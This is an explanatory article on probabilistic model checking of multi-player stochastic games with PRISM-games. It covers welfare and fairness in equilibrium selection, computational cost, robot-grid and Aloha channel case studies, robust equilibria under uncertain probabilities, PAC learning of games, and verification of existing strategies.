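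The program starts from the second round, where the best equilibrium is for both players to choose A. This equilibrium adds 3 to every payoff in the first round, so taking remains the better choice for each player. Both take, and each ends up with 1 + 3 = 4, for a sum of 8.

Now suppose both players plan to share in the first round, then choose A in the second if both shared and B otherwise. Each gets 3 + 3 = 6. A player who takes in the first round gets 4 but then only 1 in the second, for a total of 5, so neither gains by deviating. The threat to choose B is credible because both choosing B is an equilibrium of the second round. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the players' payoffs sum to 12.

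The program should choose the plan under the formal definition. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a welfare-optimal equilibrium of a stochastic game as one with the largest sum of all equilibria, as they do for a one-shot game, and they let strategies depend on the history of play. Their later proof that the algorithm finds the optimum relies on the algorithm choosing the best equilibrium in each table, which is not enough in this example. The program does return a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but its sum is the largest only among equilibria that also make the best choice in every later state, whatever happened before.

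One argument for this narrower notion is that, after a deviation, both players would do better to ignore it and choose A, so agents that can renegotiate might not believe the threat. But an engineer who programs both agents can build the threat in, and would want to know that 12 is possible.

Fairness has a similar problem, because the program ignores any inequality from earlier rounds. Suppose that in each of two rounds, two players can agree on an outcome worth 2 to one of them and 1 to the other, with either player getting the larger share, and that they get nothing if they fail to agree. By alternating, they would get 3 each. But in the last round alone, the fairest Nash equilibrium has both players randomise and get 2/3 each on average. The program chooses this equilibrium in both rounds, for a total of 4/3 each. With correlated equilibria, a shared coin toss in each round raises each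 player's expected total to 3.

### What the computation costs

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table is PPAD-complete. Problems in this class always have a solution, but Kwiatkowska and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time method for finding one. The program has to find the best equilibrium, which is closer to the problem of deciding whether some Nash equilibrium gives every player at least a stated amount. That problem is NP-complete. A table can also have exponentially many equilibria. One with 12 actions per player had 523,251, and listing them took 6,368 seconds.

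A computer can find the best correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table. The 2022 paper understates this advantage by comparing it with the difficulty of finding any Nash equilibrium, rather than the best one. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

The difference was large in the 2022 tests. The first three rows below are single randomly generated tables, and the others are complete stochastic games. All times are in seconds.

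| Model | Welfare Nash | Welfare correlated | Fair correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 4 actions each | 598.5 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| 8 players, 3 actions each | over 1,800 | 22.8 | over 1,800 |
| 10 players, 2 actions each | over 1,800 | 1.2 | over 1,800 |
| Aloha, 2 users, 2,778 states | 2.2 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| Aloha, 4 users, 68,689 states | 1,042.9 | 58.8 | not reported |
| Aloha, 5 users, 1,797,742 states | not reported | 4,936.8 | over 7,200 |

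The choice between Nash and correlated equilibria can make little difference to the running time with two players, but it can determine whether the program finishes when there are more. The long running times for fair equilibria are partly due to the slower solver.

### Fairness on a shared channel

Correlation can also improve results. In a model of three phones that interfere with one another, a signal can determine which phone next tries to raise its power. In the Nash equilibrium, the phones sometimes decide independently at random and interfere. In a game where three players invest in a common fund, correlation raised each player's expected capital. The fair version gave them equal amounts and reduced the total only slightly.

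The Aloha study looks in more detail at fairness, using a protocol for sending packets over a shared channel. If k users transmit in the same slot, each succeeds with probability q/k, where q was 0.8 in the timed runs. After a failure, a user waits a random number of slots, drawn from a range that doubles with each further failure up to a limit. Each user wants to minimise the expected time to send one packet.

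The welfare-optimal Nash and correlated equilibria coincide here. The users send in turn, and a user whose packet fails tries again only after all the remaining users have tried. This keeps the total time low, but the first user always has the shortest expected time and the last user the longest.

In the fair Nash equilibrium for two users, both follow the same random rule, so they sometimes collide, and the total expected time gets noticeably worse. In the fair correlated equilibrium, a shared signal picks who sends next. At first it is equally likely to pick any user, and later it is more likely to pick those with fewer failures, who have had fewer chances to send. All users then have the same expected time, and the total differs from the welfare optimum by less than 2%. The paper calls this difference a decrease, but the aim is to minimise these times, so fairness should increase the total.

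Even this small loss is avoidable. The users are identical, so a single random draw at the start could decide the order in which they send. Each order is an equilibrium with the same total, so every user would have the same expected time and the total would not change. The program does not find this solution because it applies the fairness rule separately in every state.

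## Strategy synthesis for interacting autonomous agents

PRISM-games produces strategies as well as numerical results, so an engineer can use it to program agents that share a space. How much the engineer can rely on a strategy depends on whether it comes from a zero-sum property or an equilibrium.

### Two robots crossing a grid

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compare the two in a study of two robots on a square grid. The robots start in opposite corners, and each tries to reach the other's starting corner. Both move at the same time, and each can go diagonally, horizontally or vertically towards its goal. Obstacles deflect a move with probability 0.25. For example, a robot heading north-west is deflected north or west with probability 0.125 each. If the robots land on the same square, they crash.

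The table gives the probability of reaching the goal without a crash when there is no time limit.

| Grid | Robot 1, if robot 2 opposes it | Each robot, at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 by 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

In the middle column, robot 2 gives up its own goal to block robot 1. A larger grid gives robot 1 more room to avoid robot 2. At equilibrium, both robots aim to reach their goals and neither has to get there quickly, so they take routes that keep them apart.

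A time limit makes the problem harder. On the 5-by-5 grid, the quickest route is four diagonal moves. If the robots have only four steps, both must take this route, and a single deflection makes a robot late. A robot makes four moves without being deflected with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. But if neither robot is deflected in its first two moves, they crash in the centre square, so each robot succeeds with probability 0.75⁴ × (1 − 0.75²), or about 0.14. On a grid with an even number of squares per side, the diagonal has no middle square, so two robots that stay on it pass each other safely.

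When the robots have slightly more time on an odd-sized grid, one keeps to the diagonal in the best equilibrium and the other takes a longer route. The robot that leaves the diagonal gains because a crash becomes less likely, even though it may run out of steps. The other robot gains more because it still has the shortest route. The robots are otherwise identical, so there is a second equilibrium in which they swap roles.

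### What each kind of strategy guarantees

Robot 1's zero-sum strategy on the 5-by-5 grid succeeds with probability at least 0.9116, apart from numerical error, whichever of the modelled actions robot 2 chooses. This guarantee assumes nothing about robot 2's goals or competence. In the model, however, robot 2 always moves towards its own goal, so the guarantee doesn't cover a real robot that stalls in the middle of the grid or turns back, unless the modeller includes those actions.

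The equilibrium value of 1 also depends on robot 2 following its part of the plan. If it doesn't, robot 1 may do worse than with the zero-sum strategy. For a simple example, take the radio users who share two time slots. In the equilibrium where user 1 sends first, user 1 is certain to succeed. If user 2 also sends in the first slot, user 1's packet is lost, whereas choosing a slot at random would have guaranteed user 1 a success probability of 1/2. User 2 loses its own packet too, so it has no reason to do this, but a faulty device might.

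An equilibrium also guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone. The three cars at an intersection would all gain by switching together from their fair Nash equilibrium to one of the other two equilibria, but no car can bring about the switch alone.

An engineer can measure how much robot 1's equilibrium strategy depends on what robot 2 does. Once robot 1's strategy is fixed, only robot 2 has choices left, and PRISM can compute the worst that robot 2 could do to robot 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do a related calculation for zero-sum strategies. They fix one side's strategy and compute the lowest and highest values the other side could then get, to show what is lost by assuming that the other side is hostile.

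### When the probabilities are uncertain

Both kinds of guarantee depend on the model's probabilities being correct. In practice, a figure such as the 0.25 chance of deflection is an estimate, like the hazard statistics in the urban driving study. An extension of PRISM-games by He and Parker replaces each probability with an interval. An imaginary player called nature then picks the values in these intervals that are worst for the coalition.

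Suppose a combination of actions leads to success (value 1) with probability 0.6, to another round (value 0.5) with probability 0.3, and to failure (value 0) with probability 0.1. The average value is 0.75. Now suppose each probability could be wrong by up to 0.05. Nature starts from the lower limits of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05, which leaves 0.15 to distribute. It adds 0.10 to failure, which brings it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.05 to another round. The average falls to 0.70.

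In a zero-sum game, nature and the opponents have the same objective, so combining them into a single player gives an ordinary two-player game. PRISM-games does the calculation above for every combination of actions, enters the results in the state's payoff table and solves the usual linear program. He and Parker prove that the value is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players. Every transition in the model must keep a probability above zero, so the intervals don't cover events that the modeller has left out.

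Equilibria are more difficult. A robust equilibrium, as He and Parker define it, must remain an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities within the intervals. They make nature a third player that minimises the sum of the other two players' values. But a player who cannot gain by deviating under the probabilities nature chooses might gain under others. The program therefore computes, for each candidate equilibrium, the most that either player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities, and rejects the candidate if this exceeds a tolerance ε.

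The filter sometimes rejects every candidate in some state, and the program then stops without an answer. For example, suppose one player's outcome depends only on its own choice between two routes, which succeed with probabilities p and q, each anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The first route is better if p is larger and the second if q is larger, so no strategy is best in every case and no robust equilibrium exists. Choosing by a fair coin toss limits the possible regret to 0.1, so an approximate equilibrium exists if ε is at least 0.1.

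He and Parker tested the method on existing PRISM-games models, allowing an error of 0.01 in most of them. Checking zero-sum properties took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities, including on models with over two million states. Computing equilibria often took much longer. The next table gives results for the robot study when the number of steps allowed equals the number of squares along one side of the grid. Each total is the sum of the two robots' probabilities of success.

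| Grid | States | Time, exact | Time, intervals | Total, exact | Total, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 226 | 0.26 s | 0.60 s | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| 8 by 8 | 3,970 | 1.03 s | 54.74 s | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 12 by 12 | 20,450 | 8.55 s | 2,895.60 s | 0.49 | 0.40 |

On the largest grid, an uncertainty of 0.01 in each probability lowers the total by almost a fifth, because the errors compound over a dozen moves. For zero-sum properties, users can also have nature resolve the uncertainty in the coalition's favour instead of against it. The two results give a lower and an upper bound on the true value.

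The largest equilibrium problem that He and Parker solved within two hours was an Aloha model, which they report as having 413,035 states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues had reported 72,566 states for the same settings, so the practical limit may be lower than 413,035.

### Learning the game from samples

The intervals can come from experience. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) describes a method that starts without the probabilities and learns them by playing. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

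The learner plays a two-player game many times and counts how often each combination of state and actions leads to each next state. For each combination, it then builds a region around the observed frequencies that very probably contains the true probabilities. The region's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The learner steers play towards combinations with too few observations. Once the regions are small enough, it searches for a robust equilibrium.

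The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends with one of two results:

- a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, and whose total value is within ε of the best exact equilibrium, if one exists
- a correct statement that no exact equilibrium exists in memoryless strategies.

The learner does not always detect when a game has no exact equilibrium. Hide-or-run has none, but the learner returned an approximate equilibrium in which player 1 hides with probability 0.999.

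Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of plays needed is at most proportional to

R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (p ε²).

Here R is the largest reward, H the number of steps in a play, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions. The probability p is the one with which the learner can guarantee reaching the hardest combination to reach. The H⁴ arises because small errors in the probabilities build up over a play and can change its value by an amount proportional to H². The estimates must therefore be more accurate by a factor of H², which takes H⁴ times as many observations. Doubling the length of a play can thus multiply the number of observations needed by 16. In He and Parker's experiments, the number of plays grew as H to the power 3.94, close to the bound. It grew as |S| to the power 1.44, more slowly than the |S|² in the bound.

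They tested the method on six small games whose true probabilities they knew. Wherever an exact memoryless equilibrium existed, the learned strategies achieved the same value as strategies computed from the true model. This took 25 to 244 million plays, depending on the game and the property.

One of the games shows why so many plays can be necessary. The players must cooperate in three consecutive states before either is rewarded. In the training run that He and Parker examined, the learned strategies were worth 0 out of a possible 2 for about the first third, then 1 until close to the end, when they reached 2. One combination of state and actions was so hard to reach that it delayed the whole run. Learning this game took 730 million plays with randomly chosen actions, compared with 43 million with the learner's targeted exploration.

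The method assumes that a single learner controls both players during training and knows the rewards and which transitions are possible. This suits a simulator or a fleet with one owner, but not an agent learning alongside others it doesn't control. According to He and Parker, equilibria would still carry over from the estimated game to the real one if independent agents could gather equally good data, but exploration would need a different method. The number of plays required also makes training more practical in a simulator, in which case the learned probabilities are only as realistic as the simulator.

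### Agents that use neural networks

PRISM-games needs a finite list of states, which is a problem for agents that perceive the world through a neural network. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) give as examples a self-driving car that classifies images with a network and an aircraft controller that uses one to help avoid collisions.

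A modeller who treats the network as a source of independent random errors could greatly understate the danger, because consecutive images are nearly identical and missing a pedestrian in one makes a miss in the next more likely. For example, if the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, the chance of three misses in a row would be only one in a million if the errors were independent.

Neuro-symbolic concurrent games avoid this by making the network part of the model. The surroundings can vary continuously, and the network turns them into an observation that conventional program logic uses to choose an action. This preserves the link between one image and the next, but PRISM-games can no longer go through the states one by one. According to the 2022 overview, work on extending the algorithms to these games was in progress.

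### Checking strategies that already exist

Some agents already have strategies, either from training or from another manufacturer. An engineer may want to know whether these strategies form an equilibrium. For a small model, the engineer can easily check this by fixing every agent's strategy except one, which leaves a one-player problem that PRISM can solve. If the remaining agent can't achieve a higher value than it already gets, it has no reason to deviate. The engineer repeats this for each agent.

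Equilibria become harder to check with many agents because the number of combined situations grows exponentially, especially if each strategy has its own memory. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) prove in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* that checking for a Nash equilibrium in games with a fixed number of steps is EXPTIME-complete, so any method takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium in these games is in PSPACE, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory and is probably easier.

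This is surprising because subgame perfection is the stricter condition. Because a subgame-perfect equilibrium must be sound after every possible history, a computer can check many decisions in parallel. A Nash equilibrium can include foolish moves in situations that never arise if everyone follows it. To find out whether a deviating player could exploit those moves, the computer must work out that player's best plan step by step.

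Rajasekaran and Vardi assume that each strategy is a machine with finitely many memory states and probabilities of limited precision. They argue that real programs have limited precision anyway. Applying the result to a large neural network would first require extracting such a machine from it, and the result would hold for the network only if the machine and the network behaved alike.

### Rationality, coordination and size

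Equilibria assume rational agents, but real agents may make mistakes or pursue goals that the model leaves out. Kwiatkowska and colleagues present game-theoretic analysis partly as a way to design protocols whose penalties and incentives withstand selfish participants. Equilibria are useful for this because no single participant would gain from reprogramming its own device. This is a good reason to use them for communication protocols, where the designer knows roughly what users want. It is a weaker reason to use them for human drivers, and zero-sum strategies are safer when an agent's motives are unknown.

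Psychological games account for one kind of missing motive by letting a player's payoff depend on beliefs as well as on what happens. For instance, a driver who expected another car to give way may be angrier when it doesn't than a driver who had no such expectation.

Even rational agents may work from different models. Robust equilibria help if the agents disagree only about probabilities. As long as each agent's estimates lie within the intervals, none expects to gain more than the tolerance by deviating. The method does not cover disagreements about what the agents want or which actions are available.

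Agents with the same model may still choose different equilibria. Selecting for welfare or fairness narrows the choice, but the program breaks ties in favour of player 1. In the robot study with a tight time limit, each robot's owner might run the program separately and list their own robot as player 1. Both robots would then take the diagonal, which is not an equilibrium and carries a high risk of a crash. The owners need to agree on the player order or a shared signal before they use the strategies.

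The number of states also multiplies with each added agent. Two robots on a 24-by-24 grid give 330,626 states, or roughly 24⁴. A third robot would bring this to about 24⁶, or 191 million, far beyond the models of just over three million states that Kwiatkowska and colleagues solved. They say that running time depends more on how many actions each coalition has than on the number of players. Their largest Aloha models were manageable because the users have only one option in most states. They put the limit for a two-hour run at hundreds of thousands of states for zero-sum properties and tens of thousands for equilibria when players have more than one option in almost every state, as the robots do. For their learning method, He and Parker suggest parallel sampling and more computing power as partial remedies, but they regard the amount of computation needed to find equilibria as a fundamental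 barrier.
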